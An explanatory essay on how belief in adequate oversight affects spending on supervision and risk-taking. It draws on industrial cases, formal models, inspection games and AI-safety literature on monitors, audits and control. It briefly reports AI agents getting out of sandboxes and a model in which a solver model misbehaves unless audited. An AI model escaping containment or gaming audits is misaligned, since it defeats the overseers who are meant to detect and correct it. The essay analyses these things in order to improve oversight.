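# How Belief in Adequate Oversight Affects Investment in Supervision and Risk-Taking

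## The claim and how it can be tested

Managers who believe that their safeguards will catch any problem have less reason to keep paying for inspections and more reason to run a dangerous system faster, more cheaply or closer to its limits. Safety engineers, economists and psychologists have studied parts of this effect for decades, mostly in industry and transport. The same question now arises for companies that use human reviewers and automated monitors to oversee AI systems. In *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, Marais and Leveson make the general claim that as perceived safety rises, investment moves from safety measures to performance, and the overstretched system faces new risks.

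In an invented example, a chemical plant makes a flammable solvent, and two workers walk the pipework every hour, looking and sniffing for leaks. Management then installs gas sensors with an alarm in the control room. After six quiet months, it cuts the patrols to one a day and raises throughput by fifteen per cent, which puts more pressure on the pipes.

*Oversight* means all the plant's arrangements for noticing and stopping a leak, including the sensors, the patrols, the shut-off valves and the inspector's visit each spring. *Supervision* is the part of oversight that needs money and effort every week, such as patrolling, maintaining the sensors and investigating alarms. The *detection rate* is the share of dangerous leaks that oversight catches, and *confidence in oversight* is the share that the managers believe it catches, even if they have never written that figure down. *Residual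 risk* is the chance of harm that remains with oversight in place. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but by luck did not, such as a leak that every sensor misses but whose vapour the wind happens to carry away from the furnace.

Writers on AI use these terms differently. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "supervision" as the umbrella term and divide it into control, which aims to prevent failures, and oversight, which often works by detecting and correcting them. The difference is mostly one of labels, since they too treat the ability to detect failures as essential to oversight. They also suggest a simple measure, coverage times detection times remediation, which is useful at the plant. Suppose the sensors cover 90 per cent of the pipework, detect 95 per cent of the leaks there, and give the operators time to stop 94 per cent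 of those. The alarm system then gives the operators time to stop about 80 leaks in 100. A manager who remembers only the 95 per cent from the sensor's data sheet will overestimate how well the system works.

### Four links

The story of the plant sounds like a single claim but it contains four, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

- (a) Decision-makers believe that oversight is adequate.
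- (b) The belief lowers their spending or effort on supervision.
- (c) The belief raises the risk they accept.
- (d) The outcome is worse because the belief was wrong.

Few studies bear on all four, so each later section states which links its evidence supports.

Several authors think link (a) is common in AI. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns that deployers (organisations that put an AI system to work, whether or not they built it) may wrongly assume that human operators will detect and deal with every anomaly. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes "fictional human oversight", in which a reviewer is present but lacks the practical capacity to judge independently, and adds that many deployers take the reviewer's mere presence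 as evidence of control. Green (2022) extends the argument towards link (c) and argues that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms give agencies a false sense of security in adopting them.

Belief must be part of the causal chain, because people don't change their behaviour in response to a safeguard they haven't noticed. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* compares two car safety features. Better brakes invite people to drive faster, but shatterproof windscreens do not. Both make the car safer, but the driver feels only the brakes. This comparison suggests a test. If people respond to protection they can see but ignore equal protection they can't, then belief explains at least part of their response.

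Links (b) and (c) can occur separately, since the plant could have cut its patrols without changing throughput, or the reverse. A more serious problem is that both changes save or earn money, so managers under pressure might have made them even without the alarm. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, read the court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl as showing a steady migration towards accident under pressure to be cost-effective. His explanation does not depend on anyone being confident in the safeguards. Marais and Leveson combine the two causes. In their diagram of complacency, a low accident rate makes oversight look needlessly costly, and this combines with budget pressure to produce less training, looser certification and fewer inspections. Evidence for link (b) therefore has to show that a cut followed an improvement in the safeguards and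 also give some reason to think that the managers would have kept the patrols if they had trusted the alarm less.

Link (d) needs separate evidence too, because a safeguard can make things worse without misleading anybody. *AI Safety* (2024) gives the example of a climber whose chalk improves her grip. She climbs higher, so she falls further when she does fall, even if she knows exactly how good the chalk is. The paper applies this pattern to AI, arguing that if a safety measure only postpones the first failure until the system is more powerful, the failure does more damage. This conclusion depends on strong assumptions, including that the failure will happen anyway. Still, a bad outcome after a safety improvement is not by itself a sign that someone overrated the improvement.

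Marais and Leveson retell a real case that connects three of the links. An Air Force system had a relief valve that an operator opened to prevent over-pressure, and a second valve as backup. One day the operator gave the command to open the first valve. Both indicator lights came on, but the valve had not moved. The operator had no reason to use the backup, and the system exploded. Investigators found that the light circuit detected only whether power was present at the valve, not the valve's position. According to Marais and Leveson, the engineers had been convinced that they didn't need to examine the wiring because there was a backup. The case includes a belief (a), a skipped check (b) and an explosion that the check might have prevented (d), but it provides no evidence for (c) because nobody in the account ran the system any harder.

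### Risk compensation, moral hazard, complacency and diffusion of responsibility

Four familiar ideas can each explain why the plant became more dangerous, and they call for different remedies.

*Risk compensation* means taking more risk because one is, or feels, better protected. At the plant, the managers raise throughput because they expect the alarm to warn them in time. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to AI by analogy with seat belts, which can lead drivers to behave more riskily, but the analogy does not measure what AI operators do. People often confuse risk compensation with risk homeostasis, a stronger hypothesis. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* distinguishes them well. Compensation is a pattern of behaviour in which one act lowers the chance of harm and induces another that raises it. Homeostasis is a supposed mental mechanism that leads people to maintain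 a preferred level of perceived risk, taking more whenever they feel it drop. If homeostasis held strictly at the plant, the managers would keep raising throughput until they felt as exposed as before. Compensation can stop well short of that, and in the mask study it was "at best partial". Rasmussen also doubted that people are guided by anything as abstract as "risk", and thought they respond to how close they feel to losing control.

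*Moral hazard* means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. The managers raise throughput because the insurer will pay for the rebuilding and the town downwind will breathe the smoke. They could do this even if they knew the alarm's faults in detail. Some authors treat the two terms as one. *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening* does so when it considers people who might put off seeing a doctor because they assume that a search engine is screening their queries for signs of illness. But those people would bear the harm themselves, so the problem is their belief about the screening. The distinction matters for policy because moving the loss back onto the managers weakens moral hazard directly but can correct a wrong estimate only if it also gives them a reason to check. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in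 *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, reach a related result in a theoretical model of liability for false AI output, where making the operator liable can be desirable only if it induces the operator to monitor the system.

*Complacency* means checking less than the real chance of failure warrants. For example, the control-room operator signs off the alarm's daily self-test without reading it because it has passed two hundred times. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, reports that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. So an operator might give an accurate detection rate if asked and still not check. Calling the operator complacent also requires some idea of how often the self-test is likely to fail.

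*Diffusion of responsibility* arises when several watchers each rely on the others. The patrol skips the far pipes because the sensors cover them, and control room staff don't follow up a faint signal because the patrol will be passing. Rasmussen described why such gaps stay hidden. When a plant has several layers of defence, breaching one has no immediate visible effect, and whether one person's shortcut is safe depends on what people in other departments have done to the remaining layers. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) recommends a paper by Scott Sagan on why more guards at nuclear sites may produce less security. But extra watchers can still be useful. A reply to Sagan, *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, accepts that the size of a guard force needs careful thought but points out that his arguments do not rule out a substantial benefit from adding guards.

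### When cutting supervision is right

If the alarm's sensors catch nearly everything the patrols would have caught, management is right to cut the patrols and may even be right to raise throughput. Paying two people to walk past sound pipes every hour uses money that could buy better valves. *Calibrated risk acceptance* means taking on risk in proportion to what oversight has been shown to catch, and allowing this is a large part of what safety equipment is for.

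Regulators accept this in principle. Under a checklist from EDPS (2026), oversight should be proportionate to the risk, with more formal and fail-safe processes where people's rights are at high risk and possibly lighter ones elsewhere. Manheim and Homewood go further and say that an AI text-adventure game arguably needs no oversight, though they add that developers find it easy to call their own products harmless. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder*, motivating people to stay vigilant costs more as AI errors become rarer, so even an employer who knew the error rate exactly might choose to pay for less vigilance. If people check less after they get a better tool, that does not by itself show that anyone has made a mistake.

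The harmful case requires confidence above the detection rate, which makes reliance on oversight *mistaken*. Reliance is *justified* when confidence is at or below the detection rate. Managers who expect 95 of every 100 leaks to be caught, when only 80 are, face four times as many escaped leaks as they planned for, and they have set patrols and throughput for the smaller number. Confidence that is too low does not cause explosions, but it leads the plant to spend money on patrols it does not need.

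Justified reliance can become mistaken without anyone changing their mind. Sensors and hourly patrols together kept the plant quiet for six months at the old pressure. Management then cut the patrols, which were part of the basis for its confidence, and raised the pressure, so the sensors were operating under conditions those six months hadn't covered. Manheim and Homewood give a similar case, in which a self-driving car's safety plan assumes a passenger able to take over, but an operator then uses the car to carry children. With advanced AI, changes in the systems themselves may make reliance mistaken. *Loss of oversight*, which draws on interviews with 25 experts, concludes that current oversight depends on properties of AI models that are likely to erode, such as reasoning in text that people can read.

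Human reviewers often have no measured detection rate to compare confidence with. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems to reduce the risks that technical safeguards leave behind, but that researchers do not yet understand the conditions under which such oversight works. A deployer that meets the requirement may still have no figure for what its reviewer catches.

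### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models show which assumptions make one link follow from another, but not how often those assumptions hold. Experimenters can isolate link (b) or (c) by raising one group's confidence and leaving another's unchanged, but usually with small stakes and over a short time. Field data come from real decisions, but firms that buy alarms differ from firms that do not, and researchers seldom observe belief directly. Researchers can watch how organisations with good safety records supervise dangerous work, but if they study only those organisations, they can't tell whether others with the same habits had accidents. AI companies' reports are the closest evidence on *AI agents*, models that carry out a task through many actions of their own, such as running code or using websites. Some of these reports concern agents that got out of a *sandbox*, a closed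 computing environment meant to keep an agent from affecting anything outside it. But the companies write the reports themselves, and Manheim and Homewood observe that firms have an incentive to hide failures, or at least not to look for them very hard.

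## Formal models of spending and risk

A model with three quantities can connect the four links. Suppose a bank has an AI agent work on its payment systems and must decide how much to let it do. Let x be the agent's amount of activity, scaled from 0 to 1 so that x is also the chance that the agent does something dangerous in a given year. Oversight catches a share q of dangerous events, so the chance of an accident is x(1 − q). An accident costs the bank 1 unit, which might stand for $100 million. The agent's work earns 0.2√x units, which rises steeply and then flattens because the bank hands over the most profitable tasks first.

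The bank can't observe the detection rate q directly, so it acts on b, its confidence in oversight, and chooses the x that maximises 0.2√x − x(1 − b). It expands until the marginal gain from extra activity, 0.1/√x, equals the marginal cost it perceives, 1 − b. This happens at x = 0.01/(1 − b)².

| Confidence b | Detection rate q | Activity x | Chance of an accident | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
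| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 2% | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% | −0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.4% | 0.036 |

If detection improves from 50 to 90 per cent and the bank knows it, its activity grows 25-fold. The chance of an accident rises from 2 to 10 per cent, but the bank accepts this risk knowingly because it ends up five times better off.

An overconfident bank chooses the same x = 1 when its actual detection rate is only 50 per cent. It then has a 50 per cent chance of an accident and loses 0.30 on average, when it could have earned 0.02. An underconfident bank, which believes the rate is 50 per cent when it is actually 90 per cent, gives up a smaller amount, 0.064.

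Smaller overestimates are harder to notice because the bank still makes money. Its average payoff is positive as long as the miss rate it assumes, 1 − b, is more than half the true one. With q at 0.5, the bank breaks even at b = 0.75, where activity is 0.16 and the chance of an accident is 8 per cent, four times what a well-informed bank would accept.

### When confidence displaces supervision

So far b has affected only activity, which is link (c). For link (b), suppose the bank can also hire a reviewer who would catch everything its existing oversight misses. The reviewer appears to be worth the expected loss she would remove, x(1 − b).

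If activity stays at 0.04, raising b from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts that apparent value from 0.02 to 0.004. If she costs 0.01, the less confident bank hires her and the more confident one doesn't. But if the detection rate is still 0.5, she is really worth 0.02, so the confident bank's cut in supervision is harmful even though activity hasn't changed, because it saves 0.01 and loses 0.02.

If activity can respond to confidence, the bank chooses x = 1 at b = 0.9, and the reviewer appears to be worth 0.10, ten times her cost. Greater confidence has made the bank more willing to pay for supervision, because it has more at stake. In this model, confidence displaces supervision only when activity grows too little to offset the fall in the believed miss rate. As b rises from 0.5 to 0.9, that rate drops to a fifth of its earlier level, so activity has to grow at least fivefold to keep the reviewer's apparent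 value from falling.

These figures give the reviewer's value at the activity level the bank has already chosen. A bank that planned ahead would also count the expansion she makes possible. With a perfect reviewer, it would run at x = 1 and earn 0.20 whatever its earlier confidence, so she would be worth 0.18 to the less confident bank and 0.10 to the more confident one, which has no room left to expand. The value of a reviewer who catches half the misses would still rise with confidence, from 0.02 to 0.05.

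Her cost is also fixed, whereas human review often costs more when there is more to review. If the bank pays reviewers by the task, the relevant figure is the value per unit of activity, 1 − b, which falls from 0.5 to 0.1 however much the business grows. The operator of a growing AI deployment could therefore spend more on monitoring software, whose cost barely depends on volume, while having people check a shrinking share of the work.

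### How much the gain curve matters

The rise in risk depends on the assumed square-root curve. Each row of the next table starts with b = q = 0.5, activity of 0.04 and a 2 per cent chance of an accident. The bank's confidence then rises to 0.9.

| What activity earns | New activity x | Accident risk if q is also 0.9 | Accident risk if q is still 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2√x | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.02 ln x, plus a constant | 0.2 | 2% | 10% |
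| 0.2√x, but nothing extra beyond x = 0.1 | 0.1 | 1% | 5% |
| 0.2√x, but nothing extra beyond x = 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.4% | 2% |

With a logarithmic gain, every doubling of activity earns the same amount. The bank's best level of activity is x = 0.02/(1 − b), where b is the detection rate it believes the reviewer achieves, so the risk it believes it is taking, x(1 − b), is always 2 per cent. When the bank believes detection has improved, it increases its activity just enough to offset the improvement, and the reviewer's apparent value stays the same. If the bank runs out of profitable work at x = 0.1, it offsets only part of the improvement. If it had already run out at 0.04, it can't profitably expand, so a true improvement in detection takes full effect in reducing risk.

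The same table shows that the harm from overconfidence depends on how much a bank could gain from more activity. A bank with nothing more to gain doesn't raise its risk when it becomes overconfident, but it is the most likely to cut the reviewer. A bank with plenty of profitable work waiting may keep her and still expand too far. Predicting which will happen in a real organisation would require knowing how much activity it is holding back because of safety concerns.

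### Insurance and self-protection

In *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972), Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker studied a related question, how insurance affects spending on self-protection. By self-protection they meant spending that makes a loss less likely, which covers most supervision. They showed that insurance can lead people to spend more on self-protection if doing so lowers their premium, even though an insured owner has less to lose.

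For the bank, the result depends on how the insurer sets its price. With full cover at a flat premium, the bank chooses x = 1 whatever it believes about its oversight. If the insurer charges 1 − q for each unit of activity, the bank's choice depends on the insurer's estimate instead of its own, so when q is 0.5 it chooses x = 0.04 even if it believes that its monitors catch 90 per cent. But the insurer must know q, and the bank must be required to buy the cover, because a bank with b = 0.9 will think the premium five times too high and otherwise refuse.

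*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which considers insurance for the most advanced AI, describes two opposing effects. Moral hazard grows with the policy limit, while insurers try to restore care through deductibles, premiums based on each customer's risk, monitoring, and conditions of cover. Ehrlich and Becker's lesson also applies to oversight: one protection does not necessarily crowd out another, and whether it does depends partly on what the decision-maker pays for extra risk.

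### The inspection game

In the bank model, the agent's dangerous acts don't depend on how closely anyone is watching, but people under inspection do respond to how closely they are watched. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, argued that many analysts forget this. A driver deciding whether to speed can't treat the chance of meeting a patrol as given, the way someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can treat the chance of rain, because the police adjust to how much speeding there is. Tsebelis called this error the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who thought he was alone on his island.

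Suppose a plant operator gains 1 by breaking a safety rule and pays a penalty of 4 if an inspector catches him. If the inspector comes with probability y, the operator gains 1 − 4y on average by breaking the rule, which is zero when y is 25 per cent. Suppose an inspection costs the inspector 1 and catching a violation is worth 5 to her. Inspecting is then worthwhile only if the operator breaks the rule more than 20 per cent of the time. In the only equilibrium, the inspector inspects 25 per cent of the time and the operator breaks the rule 20 per cent of the time, so neither can gain by changing behaviour alone.

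If the penalty rises to 10, the operator complies at first. The inspector finds nothing, so she cuts her visits, and the operator starts breaking the rule again. The process settles with inspections down to 10 per cent and the violation rate still at 20 per cent.

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) gives the result in two formulas. The inspection rate equals the gain from violating divided by the penalty, and the violation rate equals the cost of an inspection divided by the inspector's reward for catching a violation. Each side's behaviour therefore depends on the other side's payoffs. Halving the cost of an inspection would halve the violation rate, for example from 20 to 10 per cent, while a heavier penalty would reduce inspections but not violations. Tsebelis proved that rewarding compliance likewise reduces enforcement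 but not violations.

The game gives a strong form of link (b) without any mistaken belief. The inspector cuts her visits because the penalty provides some of the deterrence, and her belief about the violation rate is correct throughout. A mistaken belief can make things much worse. If a visit is worthwhile only when the operator breaks the rule at least 20 per cent of the time, and she thinks the rate is 10 per cent, she stops inspecting altogether and the operator has no reason to comply.

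These conclusions depend on several assumptions. Each side must prefer to change its behaviour in response to the other's, so the operator complies if he expects a visit and the inspector stays home if she expects compliance. Both must also know all the payoffs and play only once. In *Crime and Punishment* (1990), by Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, William Bianco objected that the game should be repeated. Safety inspectors return to the same sites, so they might keep visiting to preserve a reputation for strictness.

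*Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) argues that the no-effect result is misleading, particularly for tax evasion, because the two sides' payoffs are not independent. For instance, a tax office that keeps the fines gains more from each evader it catches when fines rise. In the formulas above, its reward increases with the penalty, so violations fall.

Ishikawa and Fontanari question whether players would ever settle at the equilibrium. They simulate populations of citizens and inspectors who copy more successful peers. In very large populations, the rates of violation and inspection cycle. In finite populations, chance eventually leads to a state where either all citizens violate or none do. The outcome with no violators is more likely when penalties are high or barely above the gain from violating, and least likely when they are intermediate.

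Their oddest result is that when there are very few inspectors for each citizen, the size of the penalty stops mattering and the outcome depends on how common violation was at the start. If violation was too rare to make inspections worthwhile, everyone eventually becomes a violator, because inspectors have no reason to inspect and nothing stops violation from spreading. Laboratory experiments can test whether real people behave like any of the players in these models.

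In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) build a version for AI training. A "solver" model attempts a task, and an "auditor" model decides whether to send the answer for a check that takes more resources. Both learn from rewards. At equilibrium, the chance of an audit equals the solver's gain from misbehaving divided by the gap between its reward and its punishment, so a harsher punishment reduces auditing. How often the solver behaves well depends only on the auditor's payoffs, including its loss from a false alarm.

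Agarwal and colleagues also find that the equilibrium is unstable, and they propose adjusting the rewards continually during training. On coding tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, this cut false answers by up to 52 per cent. The experiment is evidence for their remedy, but it doesn't measure how far auditing falls when penalties rise, the effect relevant to link (b).

### Safety work that backfires

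Economists often call risk compensation the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman's 1975 work on car safety. In AI, this effect could mean that safety research leads a lab to build or release more dangerous systems. The simplest model of this has one lab and no rivals.

The lab takes the amount of safety work, S, as given and chooses how capable a system to deploy, C. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S), which falls with capability and rises with safety work. The lab values a catastrophe at 0 and a safe deployment at C + k, where k is the value it places on life without the system. It maximises e^(−C/S) × (C + k) by choosing C = S − k, or by not deploying if S is smaller than k.

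Substituting that choice into the survival formula shows how safety work affects survival. If k is zero, the chance of survival is e^(−1), about 37 per cent, however much safety work anyone does, because the lab's choice offsets every improvement. If k is 1, the lab deploys nothing while S is at or below 1, and survival is certain. Above that level the lab deploys, and more safety work lowers the chance of survival, to 61 per cent at S = 2 and 47 per cent at S = 4, approaching 37 per cent as S grows. More safety work raises the chance of survival only when k is negative, meaning that the lab regards life without its system as worse than catastrophe.

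This is because doubling safety work, S, lets the lab have twice the capability at the same risk, and a lab that had been holding back for safety's sake then increases its capability a lot. Similarly, if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the earliest prototypes, almost nobody would fly, so few people would die in crashes.

Aviation also shows the limit of the argument, since flying eventually became very safe. Passengers gain little from a plane being flown more recklessly, so once planes were widely used, further improvements went mostly into safety. In the model, this corresponds to a ceiling on useful capability. If k is 1 and C can't usefully exceed 3, more safety work first lowers survival, to 47 per cent at S = 4, and then raises it, to 78 per cent at S = 12.

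These calculations assume that the lab knows its risks exactly. If it instead believes it has twice as much effective safety work as it does, it sets C = 2S − k. With k = 1 and S = 2, the chance of survival drops from 61 to 22 per cent.

### What competition adds

The safety-performance tradeoff model, by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe, describes several companies competing in a market. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version, explains it with a curve showing the highest performance available at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough raises the curve, so a company could become safer without losing performance. But each company also wants to outperform its rivals, and the breakthrough lets it improve performance at less risk than before. The companies all move along the curve toward higher performance, and this competition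 can cancel the entire safety gain.

The exception is companies that already operate at a "performance boundary", beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. They can't speed up in response to a safety breakthrough, so the breakthrough reduces risk. Modeling Cooperation infers that safety research may help most when companies care least about safety, because careless companies are already at the boundary. Companies that are holding back somewhat can still speed up, so small safety improvements may not reduce risk.

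A breakthrough can also raise total risk in this model, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. Such an increase requires, among other things, a safety improvement that works equally well at every level of performance. Risk in the one-lab model depends only on the ratio of C to S, which is a very similar assumption and a good reason not to treat that model's complete backfire as the normal case. A safety measure that works on today's systems but fails on much stronger ones gives the lab less reason to build the stronger ones, if the lab knows about the limitation.

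Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a race in which developers may disagree about how much safety a given amount of computing power provides. Each developer splits its computing power between performance, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. A developer who thinks safety takes little computing power concludes that less investment is needed, so the model contains links (a) and (b). Subsidizing the more worried developer usually improves safety when that developer is much more worried than its competitors, but often reduces safety when the difference is modest. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the same work, explains that the subsidy may prompt the less worried competitor to take more risk to catch up.

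Competition can also produce link (c) when nobody is overconfident. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing through the period in which AI comes to surpass human scientists. Each lab gains from arriving early and counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. The racing labs get through in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4 per cent. Raising the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent lowers the racing labs' chance of catastrophe only to 54 per cent. Gan took several inputs from an illustrative scenario, so these figures are not forecasts, but they show how much risk labs might take even when they judge it accurately.

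Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which six companies agreed in September 2026 to safety controls and audits, with no limit on speed. The audits may lower risk by increasing safety effort, but they don't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from going faster. So a lab that speeds up after a good audit might have done so anyway.

In other models, competition can increase investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) studies companies that build products on another firm's AI, and finds that competition among them generally raises their safety investment above the level that would maximise the industry's profit. Jensen and colleagues allow for a similar possibility when customers demand both qualities, as buyers of self-driving cars are likely to. The effect of competition seems to depend on whether customers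 can see and reward safety, and on how much a small lead is worth. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead brings a large advantage.

### The dangerous valley

In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) describe a "dangerous valley" in which better safeguards can harm the public even though the developer judges the risk correctly. If a system is very unsafe, the developer won't deploy it, because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too. If it is very safe, the developer deploys it and the public has little to fear. In between, the system is safe enough for the developer to benefit from deploying it, but too dangerous for deployment to be good for society.

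The bank's figures illustrate how wide such a valley might be. Suppose a developer must deploy fully or not at all, so x is 1 or 0. Deployment earns it 0.2, and an accident costs it 1 and everyone else 9. The developer deploys once the detection rate passes 80 per cent, but if nobody else benefits from the system, society as a whole gains only when detection passes 98 per cent. If safety work raises detection from 75 to 90 per cent, the developer starts deploying a system that previously posed no risk because it was not in use. On average, this leaves the developer better off by 0.10 and the rest of society worse off by 0.90.

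The argument depends on other people bearing most of the loss, which makes it a case of moral hazard as well as risk compensation. If the developer bore the full loss of 10, it would wait until 98 per cent and there would be no valley. The valley also shrinks if the public shares in the benefits. Guest and colleagues still expect safety work to be highly beneficial with suitable safeguards, such as a licensing body that can block deployments the public would not want.

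Guest and colleagues treat a false sense of security as a separate problem, in which safety work makes people think that a system, or AI in general, is less risky than it is. One example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose bizarre behaviour drew wide attention in 2023. Existing training methods could apparently have made it behave better. Guest and colleagues suggest it may have been fortunate that Microsoft hadn't used these methods successfully, since they might not work on stronger systems and the public would have missed the warning. In the numerical example, false confidence makes detection rates below the valley dangerous too. A developer who believes the detection rate is 90 per cent when it is 50 deploys a system that is bad for both society and the developer.

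### Whether developers set safety budgets this way

All these models assume that someone weighs safety against profit or speed and adjusts when the tradeoff changes. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* examines when this assumption fits an AI company. It fits a company that takes the risks seriously but is in a hurry, perhaps because a less careful competitor is a year behind. It also fits a company whose safety-minded staff can get it to give up a limited amount of profit or speed and can choose which safety measures to ask for in return. In both cases, the company adopts the measures that reduce risk most for the profit or speed given up, and it changes what it does when a safeguard requires less of that sacrifice.

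The description fails when a company adopts safety measures to satisfy people with other beliefs or priorities, such as regulators, outside assessors or poorly informed employees. It then picks the measures that satisfy them at the lowest cost. Redwood Research, which develops methods for controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy, argues that such a company has no general safety budget to increase. It also argues that how easily outsiders can understand or verify a measure may matter more than how well it works.

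This reply weakens the prediction that better safeguards lead to more risk. A company that was never holding back for safety has no restraint to relax when its monitors improve, and a law that requires human review may keep the reviewers in place however confident the managers become. The reply also implies that b in the bank model may belong to someone outside management. If a company keeps reviewers mainly because its employees or a regulator insist, it may cut them once those people trust the automated monitors, even if the managers don't know what the monitors catch.

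## Why a mistaken belief in oversight can last

The overconfident bank in the formal model loses money on average, but experience may not correct its belief, because much of what a company knows about its oversight comes from the incidents that the oversight has caught. When it has caught none, managers can't tell whether few incidents happened or the monitors missed them.

### What an empty log shows

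Suppose an AI agent completes 300 runs, each a whole task, and the company's monitor reports no incidents. By the statistical *rule of three*, if an event has not occurred in n independent trials, its probability is below about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. This is because the chance that an event with probability p does not occur in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) and falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3. For 300 runs, the limit is 1 per cent.

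Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule when many were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a complication can rule out only complication rates above 5 per cent.

The rule is more useful to surgeons than to the company, because a death on the operating table is always noticed. For the company, the rule limits only the rate of incidents that the monitor *detects*. To get a limit on the true rate, the company has to divide that limit by the share of incidents the monitor catches. If the monitor catches one in five, a detected rate of 1 per cent means a true rate of 5 per cent. If it catches one in twenty, the true rate could be 20 per cent.

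The runs must also be independent. If the 300 runs were 30 different tasks repeated ten times each, and the agent behaved the same way in every repetition, the company has only 30 independent trials. The limit on the detected rate is then about 10 per cent.

An empty log can even be more likely when incidents are more common and the monitor catches a smaller share of them. Suppose that in World A, 1 per cent of runs contain an incident and the monitor catches 90 per cent of them, while in World B, 5 per cent of runs contain an incident and the monitor catches only 10 per cent. The monitor then raises an alarm in 0.9 per cent of runs in World A and 0.5 per cent in World B. The chance of 100 runs without an alarm is 40.5 per cent in World A (0.991¹⁰⁰) and 60.6 per cent in World B (0.995¹⁰⁰).

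So silence favours World B by about 1.5 to 1, even though 45 times as many incidents escape there. Waiting longer makes the error worse, because after 300 silent runs the odds in favour of World B are more than 3 to 1. By the same reasoning, an alarm in the first 100 runs would be mildly good news, since it is more likely in World A. In this example, managers who treat alarms as a sign of danger and silence as a sign of safety would be wrong about both.

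### The confidence loop

The detection rate is fixed in the two worlds, but in practice managers partly determine it by deciding how much checking to pay for. Suppose an agent does 1,000 runs a month and causes 20 incidents. Reviewers read half the runs and find 10. One month some of the team are on leave, so they read a quarter of the runs and find 5. The managers judge danger by the number of incidents found, so they think the danger has halved. They make the smaller team permanent and later halve it. The reviewers now read 125 runs a month and find two or three incidents. The agent still causes 20, but the reviewers now miss more than 17 of them, up from 10.

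Link (b) feeds back into link (a), because confidence leads to less monitoring, which leads to fewer detections, which in turn increase confidence. The managers could avoid the error by dividing the number of incidents found by the number of runs read, which would give about 2 per cent every month. But this correction works only if the team reads enough runs. If the team shrank until it read only 10 runs a month, it would find nothing in four months out of five, and even a year without a finding would not rule out a rate of 2 per cent.

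The game theorists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine used the term *self-confirming equilibrium* for a situation in which everyone acts sensibly given their beliefs and sees nothing that contradicts them, even though some of those beliefs are false. A false belief can last because it concerns what would happen if someone acted differently, which no one does.

Managers in World B who are convinced that they are in World A could discover their mistake by having someone carefully read 100 of the runs that the monitor passed as clean. That person would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one missed incident, compared with 10 per cent in World A. But because the managers are certain, they see the check as a waste of money and never order it.

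The equilibrium is fragile if the managers have any real doubt. A manager who gave World B even a one-in-ten chance might well pay for the check, because it is very likely to settle the question. Missed incidents can also come to light in other ways, such as through a customer complaint. The next table shows how this changes the evidence from 100 quiet runs (no alarm and no complaint).

| Missed incidents that come to light anyway | Chance of 100 quiet runs in World A | Chance of 100 quiet runs in World B | What the quiet favours |
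|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 60.6% | World B, by 1.5 to 1 |
| One in ten | 40.1% | 38.5% | Almost neither |
| Half | 38.5% | 6.2% | World A, by about 6 to 1 |

A mistaken belief in adequate oversight will probably last longest where missed incidents do no visible damage, or where the damage appears late or affects people who don't know whom to tell.

### Cuts that seem to cost nothing

A company may also keep believing its oversight is adequate because the harm from dropping a check can take a long time to appear. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies to explain why companies neglect maintenance and other improvement work. When managers demand more output, workers find the time by skipping maintenance and documentation. Output rises at once, but the equipment deteriorates only later. Mechanics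 then have to leave planned maintenance to repair breakdowns, which leads to more breakdowns. Repenning and Sterman call this pattern the capability trap.

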